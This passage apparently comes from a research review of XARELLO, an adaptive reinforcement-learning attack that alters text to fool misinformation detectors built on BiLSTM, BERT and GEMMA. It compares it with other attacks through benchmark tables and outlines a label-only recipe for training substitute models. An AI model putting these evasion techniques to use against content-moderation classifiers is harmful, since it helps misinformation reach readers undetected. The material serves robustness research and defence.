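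The three victims differ greatly in size and training. The BiLSTM has about a million parameters and learns each task from scratch, while BERT and GEMMA, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, are pretrained. On fact-checking, the F1 scores of the BiLSTM, BERT and GEMMA are 0.75, 0.94 and 0.97. On propaganda, they are only 0.49, 0.64 and 0.63, so the victims make many mistakes even without an attack. Some attacks counted as successes in the untargeted test correct such a mistake, so they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense.

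The BODEGA score of an altered text $x'$ is a product of three numbers:

$$B(x, x') = C \times S \times \left(1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}\right)$$

The first factor, $C$, is 1 if the label flips and 0 otherwise. The second, $S$, measures similarity in meaning from 0 to 1 using BLEURT, a neural network that rates how similar two sentences are. In texts with several sentences, BODEGA matches each sentence with its altered version and averages the ratings. The last factor measures similarity in spelling. In it, $d$ is the edit distance and the vertical bars denote a text's length in characters.

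Replacing "causes" with "provokes" in the orange-juice sentence takes six edits, and the longer of the two sentences has 37 characters, so the spelling factor is $1 - 6/37 = 0.84$. If the label flips and the BLEURT score is 0.80, the overall score is $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.84 = 0.67$. The misspelling "cuases" takes only two edits, so its spelling factor is 0.94. In a long article, either change would leave this factor close to 1.

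An attack's overall score is its average over all texts, with each failure counted as zero. An attack that rarely succeeds but makes tiny changes can therefore score the same as one that succeeds often but makes larger changes, so the separate success rates also matter.

### How much better is it than a search?

Przybyła and colleagues compared XARELLO with BERT-ATTACK, the strongest search in the original BODEGA experiments. They also ran an unadapted, or "raw", version of XARELLO, which follows the same attack schedule but has learned nothing from the victim. In the untargeted test, the averages over the four tasks were:

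| Victim | BERT-ATTACK, score | Raw XARELLO, score | Adapted XARELLO, score | BERT-ATTACK, queries | Raw XARELLO, queries | Adapted XARELLO, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.513 | 0.461 | 0.678 | 417 | 295 | 90 |
| BERT | 0.436 | 0.351 | 0.463 | 412 | 382 | 308 |
| GEMMA | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.578 | 479 | 305 | 234 |

XARELLO had a higher average score than BERT-ATTACK against every victim and used fewer queries in the attack phase, though adaptation takes many more. DeepWordBug used even fewer queries than XARELLO against BERT and GEMMA, about 177 each, but its scores were only 0.275 and 0.141.

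The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Victim | BERT-ATTACK, score | Raw XARELLO, score | Adapted XARELLO, score | BERT-ATTACK, queries | Adapted XARELLO, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BiLSTM | 0.527 | 0.466 | 0.632 | 61 | 15 |
| Propaganda | BERT | 0.429 | 0.360 | 0.512 | 80 | 30 |
| Propaganda | GEMMA | 0.460 | 0.474 | 0.697 | 78 | 15 |
| Fact-checking | BiLSTM | 0.598 | 0.640 | 0.817 | 133 | 5 |
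| Fact-checking | BERT | 0.535 | 0.559 | 0.773 | 147 | 7 |
| Fact-checking | GEMMA | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.775 | 192 | 7 |
| Rumours | BiLSTM | 0.292 | 0.244 | 0.650 | 986 | 84 |
| Rumours | BERT | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.227 | 774 | 632 |
| Rumours | GEMMA | 0.300 | 0.228 | 0.314 | 703 | 539 |
| News bias | BiLSTM | 0.636 | 0.496 | 0.612 | 488 | 256 |
| News bias | BERT | 0.601 | 0.340 | 0.341 | 648 | 564 |
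| News bias | GEMMA | 0.546 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 943 | 374 |

XARELLO scored higher than BERT-ATTACK in all nine combinations outside news bias and lower in all three on news bias. Three of these gaps (GEMMA on rumours, and the BiLSTM and GEMMA on news bias) are smaller than 0.03. With about 400 texts per test, gaps that small could be due to chance.

XARELLO did best on fact-checking. Against BERT, it needed 7.4 queries on average, while BERT-ATTACK needed 146.7, about 20 times as many. It succeeded on 99.5% of the texts, compared with 77.0% for BERT-ATTACK. However, changing a single name or date can most easily change the correct label in fact-checking, and neither the success rate nor the query count shows whether this happened.

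On propaganda, XARELLO succeeded against BERT on 96% of the sentences and BERT-ATTACK on 70%, but XARELLO's successful texts were less similar to the originals in meaning (0.61 compared with 0.68) and spelling (0.83 compared with 0.90). Its higher score here therefore comes entirely from succeeding more often. XARELLO often replaces parts of words, which can leave non-words in the sentence.

### What does adaptation add?

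Raw XARELLO's results show that the attack schedule is quite effective even without learning. With up to 200 attempts and no knowledge of the victim, raw XARELLO flipped BERT's answer on 86% of the fact-checking texts. It also scored slightly higher than BERT-ATTACK on this task against all three victims.

Adaptation raised the average score by 0.217 against the BiLSTM, 0.112 against BERT and 0.137 against GEMMA. On fact-checking against BERT, XARELLO's lead over BERT-ATTACK is 0.238, and adaptation accounts for 0.214 of it. In that setting, adaptation raised the success rate from 86% to 99.5%, similarity in meaning from 0.71 to 0.80 and similarity in spelling from 0.90 to 0.97, and reduced the number of queries from 74 to 7.

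The reward doesn't measure similarity, so these improvements in similarity must be a side effect. If an attacker picks effective replacements first, it succeeds in the early, short episodes, before it has changed many words.

The largest gain was on rumours against the BiLSTM, where the score rose from 0.244 to 0.650. Przybyła and colleagues built the rumour dataset for BODEGA from threads about six events and reserved one, the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, for the development and attack texts. XARELLO practised on the development texts, so its practice and test threads were about the same event, while the victim had trained only on the other five. Some of what XARELLO learned may apply only to discussions of that event, so the result may overstate how much it would gain on others. Against BERT and GEMMA, though, the gains were less than 0.09 despite the same overlap.

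The comparison with raw XARELLO also can't show how much of what the network learned is specific to this victim. The network may have found a flaw in one BERT classifier or learned which words affect any propaganda detector. One could test this by adapting the network to the BiLSTM and then using it against BERT, but the experiments don't include this test. If it did almost as well as a network adapted to BERT, most of what it learned would be about the task rather than the victim.

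### Why did it fail on long news articles?

Adaptation made almost no difference on news articles against BERT, where the score rose from 0.340 to 0.341. XARELLO succeeded on 58% of the articles, compared with 56% for the raw version and 97% for BERT-ATTACK.

One reason is the number of possible actions. Przybyła and colleagues point out that news articles often fill the 512-token window, which gives $512 \times 20 = 10{,}240$ actions at every step. During the adaptation phase, the attacker takes at most $5 \times 5 \times 20 = 500$ steps on any one text. Those steps could in principle cover nearly all of the about 480 possible replacements in a 24-word propaganda sentence, but less than 5% of those in a full-length article.

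Another reason is that episodes in the adaptation phase end after five changes. A long article contains many signs of bias, so five replacements are often too few to flip the label, and the attacker rarely receives the reward of 1. It then has to learn from the graded rewards, which are probably tiny when one word out of several hundred changes. In the attack phase, episodes on long texts have 25 to 250 steps, so the network has to estimate the value of changes to texts much more heavily altered than any it trained on.

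Discounting makes late successes count for even less. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a flip on the fifth step is worth only

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

when the attacker values its first step. An immediate fall of seven percentage points in the victim's confidence would be worth more than that. The network therefore learns to prefer quick gains over changes that prepare a later flip.

Przybyła and colleagues suggest longer episodes during adaptation, with lengths that increase as they do in the attack phase. This would probably help only if the discount factor were also raised. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a flip on the 25th step is worth about 0.00000006 at the first step, which is too little to influence the network.

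The query counts are consistent with this explanation. If every failed attack on a news article used all 1,000 steps, failures would account for about 417 of the average 564 queries. Successful attacks would then have averaged about 250 steps, as many as the first stage allows, so the network didn't often pick effective changes straight away.

XARELLO can still work well on long texts. Rumour threads average 320 words, yet against the BiLSTM it needed only 84 queries per thread, compared with 986 for BERT-ATTACK. The direction of the attack also makes a big difference. In the targeted test, where the attacker only has to make recognised rumours look credible, XARELLO succeeded on every thread against the BiLSTM with an average of 5.6 queries. Against GEMMA, it needed 46 queries in the targeted test and 539 in the untargeted one. Only a third of the threads in the dataset are rumours, so the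 victims may lean towards calling a thread credible. Making a rumour look credible would then take few enough changes to succeed within five steps during adaptation.

On news articles, the targeted test didn't help. XARELLO scored 0.247 against BERT, compared with 0.567 for BERT-ATTACK.

### Was GEMMA really the weakest victim?

Przybyła and colleagues write in their introduction that GEMMA "surprisingly appears the most vulnerable to the adaptive attack". Their averages don't support this, since XARELLO scored 0.678 against the BiLSTM and 0.578 against GEMMA. The targeted averages are in the same order, with 0.660 for the BiLSTM, 0.634 for GEMMA and 0.492 for BERT. GEMMA was the most vulnerable victim on propaganda, but on average it was more vulnerable than BERT and less vulnerable than the BiLSTM.

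Most of GEMMA's extra vulnerability compared with BERT was present before adaptation. Raw XARELLO scored 0.090 higher against GEMMA than against BERT, and adaptation widened the gap only to 0.115. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, scored just 0.141 against GEMMA, compared with 0.275 against BERT. GEMMA therefore seems particularly vulnerable to replaced words or word parts, rather than to altered text in general.

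Przybyła and colleagues leave the cause to later work, but suggest that their datasets may be too small for tuning such a large network, or that very large models may have a more fundamental weakness. The fact-checking results fit the first explanation fairly well. This task had by far the most training data, 172,763 examples, and XARELLO scored almost the same against BERT (0.773) and GEMMA (0.775). On propaganda, with 12,675 examples, it scored 0.185 higher against GEMMA. But the gap was just as large on news, with 60,235 examples, although XARELLO's poor search on long articles may distort that comparison.

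Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in the usual way, but for GEMMA they saved computing power by adjusting only a small set of added weights at reduced numerical precision. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of this shortcut from the effect of model size.

BERT was the hardest victim for XARELLO on average, even though the attacker's network and candidates also come from BERT. Evidently, resembling the victim closely wasn't enough for the attacker to adapt well.

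### What the design leaves out

XARELLO can't insert or delete words, although deleting a word is often one of the simplest ways to change a text while keeping its meaning. Przybyła and colleagues left out both operations to limit the number of actions. XARELLO also treats parts of words like whole words, so it can replace a fragment in the middle of a word without checking whether the result is a real word. The network is built for classifiers with two labels, since its heads correspond to the two possible verdicts.

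Tuning was very limited because adaptation is slow. Each adaptation took from 18 hours (BiLSTM on propaganda) to 42 hours (BERT on news) on a single high-end graphics processor. Przybyła and colleagues chose the settings using a smaller version of the attacker, with inputs of at most 128 tokens and 1,500 propaganda texts for training. They compared 10 candidates with 20, training with and without the memory, 20 epochs with 50, and several schedules for reducing random actions, but none of these choices made much difference.

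The settings that Przybyła and colleagues used for 700-word articles come from those tests on the shortest texts in the benchmark, which are weak evidence about long texts. For example, the discount factor may hardly matter on sentences where a flip usually takes a few changes, but could matter a lot on articles. Przybyła and colleagues expect that more candidates would almost certainly improve the attack but make adaptation take even longer.

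The results also come from 12 adaptations, one for each combination of task and victim. Reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs, as Roth and colleagues found with their trained paraphraser. The XARELLO paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it's unclear how stable its scores are.

### Later searches score higher but need more queries

Within weeks of XARELLO's publication, searches without reinforcement learning had reached higher scores on the same tasks. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility*, report the results of a competition that used BODEGA's attack texts and its BiLSTM and BERT victims. One entry, BeamAttack, keeps several partly altered versions of a text at once and tries to improve each of them with replacements from a language model. It can also remove words. Against BERT, it compares with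 XARELLO as follows:

| Task | XARELLO, score | XARELLO, queries | BeamAttack, score | BeamAttack, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.51 | 30 | 0.62 | 4,097 |
| Fact-checking | 0.77 | 7 | 0.79 | 1,391 |
| Rumours | 0.23 | 632 | 0.59 | 10,619 |
| News bias | 0.34 | 564 | 0.85 | 4,328 |

XARELLO and BeamAttack score nearly the same on fact-checking, but BeamAttack uses almost 200 times as many queries. On news and rumours, BeamAttack scores far higher, so these texts have adversarial examples that are good by BODEGA's measure, but XARELLO doesn't find them. BeamAttack's scores somewhat overstate how well it works, because human judges found that few of its altered fact-checking texts kept their meaning.

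XARELLO's low query count matters more when the victim limits the number of attempts. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* allowed each attack only 50 queries per text. BERT-ATTACK succeeded against BERT on 31% of the fact-checking texts but on none of the news articles, because ranking the words of an article uses up all 50 queries. Even with settings that narrowed its search, BeamAttack succeeded on 10% of the fact-checking texts and none of the articles.

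That comparison didn't include XARELLO, but its published average of 7.4 queries on fact-checking gives a lower bound on its success rate. At most $7.4 / 50 \approx 15\%$ of the texts can have taken 50 queries or more, since a larger share would push the average above 7.4. An adapted XARELLO would therefore have succeeded on at least 85% of the fact-checking texts within the limit. The same calculation gives no useful bound for news articles, where the average of 564 queries exceeds 50.

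## How does learning the victim first differ from the earlier attacks?

XARELLO wasn't the first attacker to learn from a victim. In 2017, Wong already described an attack that learns to fool a fixed classifier by interacting with it repeatedly. The attacks since then differ in what they learn, how long it stays useful, and whether they go on learning while they attack a new text:

| Attacker | Victims | Feedback it needs | What it learns | How long this lasts | Does it learn during the attack? |
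|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator by Wong (2017) | Naive Bayes spam filter | Probabilities | How to rewrite spam | Many texts, one victim | Yes, it has no separate attack phase |
| Generator by Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) | Two convolutional networks, for film reviews and news topics | Probabilities | How to rewrite a text, and how to imitate the victim's answers | Many texts, one victim | No |
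| Score-based attack by Zang and colleagues (2020) | ALBERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and a commercial service | Probabilities | Which positions and substitutes work in one sentence | One text | Yes |
| Label-only attack by Zang and colleagues (2020) | The same three models and another commercial service | Labels, plus probabilities from a BERT stand-in | A starting policy for any sentence | Many texts, several victims | Yes |
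| ReinforceBug, by Sabir and colleagues (2021) | Recurrent networks for spam, toxic comments and reviews | Probabilities | Which edits work on frequent words | Many texts, one victim | Apparently not |
| SDM-ATTACK, by Fang and colleagues (2023) | BERT classifiers | Probabilities | Which word to change next | Many texts | No |
| XARELLO, by Przybyła and colleagues (2024) | BiLSTM, BERT and GEMMA, for misinformation | Probabilities during adaptation, then apparently only labels | The value of each possible replacement | Many texts, one victim | No |

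The score-based attack by Zang and colleagues updates its policy throughout the attack on a text, then discards the policy. XARELLO keeps what it learned from thousands of practice texts but doesn't learn from new ones. It only tracks which changes it has tried on the current text, so it can make the same mistake on the next text.

An attacker could in principle pre-train a reusable policy and also update it during an attack, but those updates are slower than updates to a sentence-specific policy. Zang and colleagues give this as a reason for using their reusable policy only in its pre-trained version. Its position network has about 24,600 weights, whereas the sentence-specific policy needs only one number per position, or about 21 for an average film-review sentence.

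The attackers also begin training differently. Vijayaraghavan and Roy first train their generator on paraphrases, while XARELLO starts with random replacements and has to find successful attacks on its own. *CAMOUFLAGE* criticizes several reinforcement-learning methods for needing examples of successful attacks to learn from. This is a minor problem on short texts, where even an unadapted XARELLO often flips the label, but a more serious one on news articles, where successes during adaptation are rare.

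### Three ways to store knowledge about a victim

An attacker can store what it has learned about its victim in a substitute model, a generator or a Q-function. Suppose someone has trained one of each on the same misinformation classifier and now wants to alter "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" without querying it.

The substitute model predicts the victim's answer to any text. It might give the original an 88% probability of being non-credible and the version with "provokes" 45% (all numbers in this example are invented). The attacker can run a whole search, such as TextFooler's, on the substitute and send the victim only the final text. The victim may give a different answer, because the substitute is an imperfect copy.

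The generator produces a finished rewrite, such as "Consuming orange juice brings DEATH!" It gives higher probability to the kinds of rewrites that earned high rewards in training, but those probabilities don't predict the victim's answer. If the attacker generates 48 versions, as Roth and colleagues do, it still has to query the victim to find out which ones work.

The Q-function gives every available replacement a value, perhaps 0.40 for changing "causes" to "provokes" and 0.10 for changing "Drinking" to "Consuming". The attacker can make the highest-valued change, rank the changes to the new text and continue without querying the victim. But the Q-function doesn't show when the label has flipped, so XARELLO queries the victim after each change. XARELLO also needs the victim's label for the original text to choose between its two output heads, although an attacker who expects the text to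 be flagged can assume that label.

On fact-checking texts, XARELLO fooled the BiLSTM every time but needed an average of 5.0 queries per text, so the highest-valued change wasn't always enough, even in this very favourable setting.

A substitute can also rank replacements, but less directly. If $\hat f_p(x)$ is its estimate of the victim's probability for "non-credible", and $x_{j,k}$ is the text with candidate $k$ at position $j$, the predicted progress from that replacement is

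$$\big[\hat f_p(x_{j,k}) - \hat f_p(x)\big]\,\big[1 - 2f(x)\big].$$

Except when the label flips or the position holds no word, XARELLO's Q-function estimates this same progress plus the discounted value of later changes.

To rank all the replacements in a full-length article, the substitute would have to process up to 10,240 altered versions, whereas XARELLO's network processes the article once. But the substitute can score any text, including one with a deleted word or a reordered sentence, while XARELLO's network can only score replacements.

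The policies of ReinforceBug and SDM-ATTACK are closer to a generator because they store which choices worked, but each choice is a single edit or position instead of a token in a new text. XARELLO uses its Q-function in much the same way in its attack phase. It always takes the highest-valued action, so only the order of the values matters. Przybyła and colleagues don't report how accurate the values are. To see what the network had learned about propaganda, they read 67 of its adversarial examples instead of inspecting the values, and noticed, for example, that XARELLO often replaced emotive words with "new" or "big".

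### How to build a substitute from labels alone

Substitute models are older than all the attacks in the table. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits on the servers of a company called MetaMind. The service returned only labels, and they built a substitute from these labels as follows:

1. Collect a few images. In one test, they drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad.
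2. Send the images to the victim and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the substitute's output for the victim's label.
5. Add the new images to the old ones and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the number of images, so six rounds turn 100 images into $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$. The attackers then used the substitute's gradients to alter 10,000 other images, and the victim misclassified 78.7% of them. The training queries average 0.64 per altered image. When the attackers started with 150 images from a standard test set instead, the misclassification rate rose to 84.2%.

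The substitute built from hand-drawn digits was 67% accurate, while the victim was about 95% accurate. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy fooled the victim at least about as often as examples from two substitutes with 71% accuracy. A quite inaccurate substitute can therefore still be useful to an attacker, as long as it makes mistakes on similar inputs to the victim.

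Step 4 doesn't work on text, because an attacker can't shift a word by 0.1. Vijayaraghavan and Roy point out that few people had tried substitute models on text. They train the substitute inside their generator on real texts that the victim hasn't seen. Wong suggests a simpler approach for spam filters: create examples against a known model and hope they also fool the real filter.

How well this works depends on transfer, meaning how often examples made for one model also fool another. Sabir and colleagues tested the examples ReinforceBug made for each victim on three other classifiers for the same task. The success rates ranged from 16% to 72% and averaged 46%. Nobody had trained these classifiers to imitate the victim, so examples made on a substitute trained to do so might transfer better.

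The "virtual victim" in the label-only attack by Zang and colleagues isn't a substitute in this sense either, because they chose it without using the real victim's answers. They also transfer a policy from it rather than finished examples.

### Was XARELLO the first of its kind?

Przybyła and colleagues claim that theirs is the first adaptive attack on misinformation text in which "a victim vulnerability model is first explicitly learned" and then used. The earlier attacks in the table don't contradict this, because none of them targets a misinformation detector. The claim isn't limited to reinforcement learning. The XARELLO paper cites other work involving reinforcement learning, including *ANTI-Disinformation* (2023), whose title describes an attack and defence network for disinformation detection.

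Outside misinformation, the idea of learning the victim first is older than the claim might suggest. The 2019 generator already contained a substitute for its victim, though not a model of the victim's weaknesses. ReinforceBug came closer in 2021 by scoring the importance of each frequent word and learning edits to make. Sabir and colleagues conclude that the words and edits "can generalize the vulnerabilities of the target models". They are effectively a vulnerability model, though a crude one, since each word has the same importance wherever it appears.

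The XARELLO paper doesn't cite ReinforceBug, *Learning to Attack*, SDM-ATTACK or LUNATC, the reusable attack policy that Maimon and Rokach published in 2022.

What XARELLO adds for misinformation text is a separate adaptation phase, a value for every replacement at every position, and a test of how much adaptation helps. Each has at least a partial precedent elsewhere:

- ReinforceBug and SDM-ATTACK also train on one set of texts and attack another.
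- LUNATC uses Q-learning, so it too must estimate values for the changes it can make. SDM-ATTACK's network scores only positions.
- Vijayaraghavan and Roy tested their generator without reinforcement learning, and Fang and colleagues tested a word finder with random weights.

XARELLO's evaluation is broader than the earlier ones, covering four tasks and three victims and measuring queries and similarity as well as success. This broader evaluation is probably the paper's most useful contribution, because most of the earlier results don't separate the benefit of learning from that of a good search procedure or a large choice of edits.

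Attackers can also save queries without learning the victim first. Przybyła's later attack, in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, splits a language model's rephrasings into separate edits and works within a query limit. The paper claims the best results on BODEGA.

### Was the 2019 attack really less challenging?

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that XARELLO resembles the 2019 generator, but call the earlier setup "less challenging" because its victims were convolutional networks that classified sentiment and news topics. This is fair when XARELLO's victim is BERT or GEMMA, which are larger, pretrained models. It's less convincing for the BiLSTM, another small network trained from scratch, and XARELLO's lead over BERT-ATTACK was largest against that victim.

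The argument about tasks is weaker, because misinformation is harder to classify than sentiment, and a task that is hard for the victim can be easy for the attacker. The two convolutional networks were about 90% accurate, whereas XARELLO's victims made many mistakes on propaganda even without an attack, and XARELLO flipped their answers on nearly every sentence. Przybyła and colleagues say that the BiLSTM is easier to attack because it is a weaker classifier.

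In other ways, the 2019 attacker had a harder task. It attacked long film reviews, while XARELLO did best on single sentences and short claims. It also had to generate each text in full, apparently in one attempt, whereas XARELLO can try many times. Przybyła and colleagues describe the earlier system as searching for word substitutions, but it also paraphrases and introduces misspellings.

Running the 2019 generator against BODEGA's victims would compare it more fairly with XARELLO. The XARELLO experiments include only BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug as outside competitors, and neither learns.

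### Two meanings of "adaptive"

XARELLO is adaptive because it learns from one victim's responses. In research on defences, however, an "adaptive" attack usually means one that someone designs with a particular defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested against such attacks. They got past all thirteen and reduced accuracy substantially below what the original papers had reported.

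Tramèr and colleagues worked in a white-box setting, with full knowledge of each model and its defence. One of these defences keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the network's predictions jump, so an attacker has no useful gradient. The researchers note that a score-based or decision-based attack sometimes works when gradients fail.

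"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" found that a defence's designers had often reused an attack on an older defence without considering how to change it for the new one. The paper mainly concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to be tuned to the defence it targets. XARELLO adapts entirely automatically, and the victims in its experiments had no special defences. A classifier that withstands XARELLO could therefore still fail against an attack designed for that classifier.

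The two kinds of adaptation can lead to the same result. Suppose a platform corrects spelling before it classifies a text. A person who knew this would avoid misspellings. XARELLO would learn to prefer other changes without being told about the correction, because a corrected misspelling would leave the victim's confidence unchanged and earn no reward. But it could choose only among the 20 candidates that BERT supplies for each position. If the defence made nearly all of those useless, a person would have to redesign the attacker, perhaps by letting it delete words.

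If the platform added its spelling correction after the adaptation phase, the frozen network would keep giving high values to misspellings that no longer worked.

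## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

If someone changes "the movie is good" to "the movie is bad", a sentiment classifier should change its answer. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives this as an example of an invalid attack. The classifier's new answer is right, so the classifier has made no error. A success rate that includes such cases overstates how easy the victim is to fool.

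A text can keep its label without keeping its meaning. A film review, for example, can lose much of its content and still be clearly negative. More rarely, a change preserves the meaning but alters the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English.

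### How a reward can favour a change of meaning

The rewards in XARELLO and *Learning to Attack* contain no term for preserving meaning, so both attackers rely on their lists of candidate words to do that. But the candidates that change the meaning are often the ones that affect an accurate classifier most. Suppose the candidates for "good" are "decent", "fine" and "bad". A sentiment classifier should hardly react to the first two but should change its prediction on the third, so "bad" gets the highest reward. A greedy search would also choose "bad", but a trained policy can learn to prefer such replacements in every later text.

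A penalty for lost similarity helps only if it is large enough and the similarity measure is accurate. SDM-ATTACK gives its similarity penalty a weight of 0.2. Leaving fluency aside, a drop of two percentage points in the victim's confidence is therefore enough to offset a 0.10 loss in similarity.

A measure used in the reward is also weak evidence of the altered texts' quality, because the attacker was trained to score well on it. The clearest case is the paraphraser by Roth and colleagues, which learned to write texts that passed the automatic checks, although human judges often found that they no longer fit their original label.

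### What the similarity measures miss

Edit distance measures differences in spelling, so a word's opposite can score as closer to it than a near-synonym does. Changing "good" to "bad" in "the movie is good" takes three edits, and BODEGA's spelling factor is $1 - 3/17 = 0.82$. Changing "good" to "excellent" takes nine edits, and the factor is $1 - 9/22 = 0.59$.

Embedding similarity has a related problem, because two sentences that share most of their words tend to have similar vectors. TextFooler measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores correlate at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. But an attacker picks out the altered texts that fool the classifier, so the encoder's mistakes may be much more common among them than on the benchmark. In one of TextFooler's examples, a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly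 sappy motorbike".

TextFooler also compares the vectors of individual words. Morris and colleagues note that these vectors come from a method designed to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. "Ride" and "motorbike" are related enough to pass this comparison, although they are neither synonyms nor antonyms.

BLEURT, the network that BODEGA uses, rates sentences without taking the classifier's task into account, so it may give a claim a high rating even if changing one date has reversed the correct label. Averaging over sentences can hide such a change in a longer text. If nine sentences in an article score 1.0 and the tenth scores 0.3, the average is 0.93, even if the tenth sentence determined the label.

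BeamAttack's results suggest that this matters in practice, since it scored well on fact-checking although few of its altered texts there kept their meaning.

### What human judges found for two learned attackers

Vijayaraghavan and Roy took 100 random altered texts that had fooled the victim and showed each one to three workers. The workers labelled each text's sentiment and rated its similarity to the original from 0 (very different) to 3 (very similar). Their labels matched the original label in 94.6% of the judgements, so two or more of the three workers can have disagreed with it on at most eight texts.

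The average similarity was only 1.916 out of 3. Vijayaraghavan and Roy take this as a sign that the texts kept their meaning, but the score fits better with texts that kept their sentiment and lost some of their content. The workers also saw the original text, which may have influenced their labels if they saw it before choosing them. They didn't label any unaltered texts, so there is no baseline for the 94.6%.

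Fang and colleagues did include a baseline. Three crowd-workers judged 100 random successes of SDM-ATTACK on IMDB and on MNLI, an entailment dataset. Agreement with the true label fell from 95% on the original texts to 90% on the altered ones for IMDB, and from 88% to 79% for MNLI. The workers also judged TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its label agreement gives a rough estimate of how often it produced a valid adversarial example:

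| Texts | Attack | Success rate (%) | Labels that matched (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 88.7 | 84 | 75 |
| IMDB | BERT-ATTACK | 88.2 | 83 | 73 |
| IMDB | SDM-ATTACK | 91.4 | 90 | 82 |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 76.5 | 77 | 59 |
| MNLI | BERT-ATTACK | 78.1 | 77 | 60 |
| MNLI | SDM-ATTACK | 78.7 | 79 | 62 |

The products are somewhat too low because people also disagree with the labels of some unaltered texts. Still, they suggest that SDM-ATTACK's higher success rate didn't come from changing more labels. On IMDB, its lead over TextFooler grows from 3 points to 7.

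This evidence is encouraging, but it covers so few texts that gaps of a few points could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues also removed ratings with "large differences" before averaging, and these may well have included ratings of the texts whose meaning was most in doubt.

### Stricter tests of ordinary searches

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues preserve the meaning of the text they alter. They asked judges to rate their agreement that the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed an average of at least 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. In a separate test, judges correctly distinguished TextFooler's altered film-review sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

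They then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine to 0.9 for replacement words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. They give TextFooler's own minimum for words as 0.5, though its paper says 0.7. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but success against BERT collapsed:

| Texts | Meaning, original rules | Meaning, strict rules | Success, original rules (%) | Success, strict rules (%) |
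|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

Such strict limits also exclude many good synonyms, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that most of TextFooler's successes were invalid. The success rate depends heavily on the limits, especially the word limit. Removing the word limit raised success on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. SDM-ATTACK accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity above 0.5, so its success rate would probably fall sharply under the same limits.

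In the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, including examples from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. None of the nine attacks uses reinforcement learning. Participants saw altered and unaltered texts in mixed order and labelled each one without seeing its original.

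The raters gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts, but also 21.4% of the originals. When they saw both versions, they rated the preservation of meaning at 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

These figures may make the attacks look worse than they are in normal use. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily altered texts may be overrepresented. This probably affected the meaning ratings more than the labels, since they found that the share of changed words had no effect on whether people chose the correct label.

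Participants gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which isn't significantly below the figure for the original texts. They did worse on the three attacks that take replacements from a language model's predictions, correctly labelling 71.1% of texts from BERT-ATTACK and 55.4% from both BAE and CLARE. Guessing would give about 50%. A word that fits the context can easily have the wrong meaning. For example, both "great" and "awful" fit in "the film was ___".

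The same problem may affect XARELLO, which also takes its candidates from BERT's predictions. Like BERT-ATTACK, it gives BERT the original word instead of masking it, so BERT-ATTACK's 71.1% is probably the closest guide, though a rough one because the study covered only sentiment.

### What XARELLO did to its texts

Przybyła and colleagues read 67 of XARELLO's successful examples against BERT, all from the targeted propaganda test. They did the analysis themselves, without independent judges, and didn't report how many of the examples kept their meaning or their label.

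XARELLO relied heavily on replacing parts of words. In one sentence, doctors warned that something would continue to "spread and worsen", and XARELLO changed this to "slow and badn". "Badn" isn't a word, and "slow" is close to the opposite of "spread", so the warning is lost. But the change takes only ten character edits, so the spelling factor for the quoted part of the sentence is still about 0.85.

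Other invented words are easier to read. "Menace" became "meace", and "hypocritically" became "hypoclipically". "Vocations" became "vassations", which could pass for a rare or archaic word.

XARELLO also replaced charged words with bland ones. "That type of injustice" became "that type of work", and "his aggressive behaviour" became "his own behaviour". About half of these replacements made the sentence ungrammatical. For example, "from the american people" became "from the my us".

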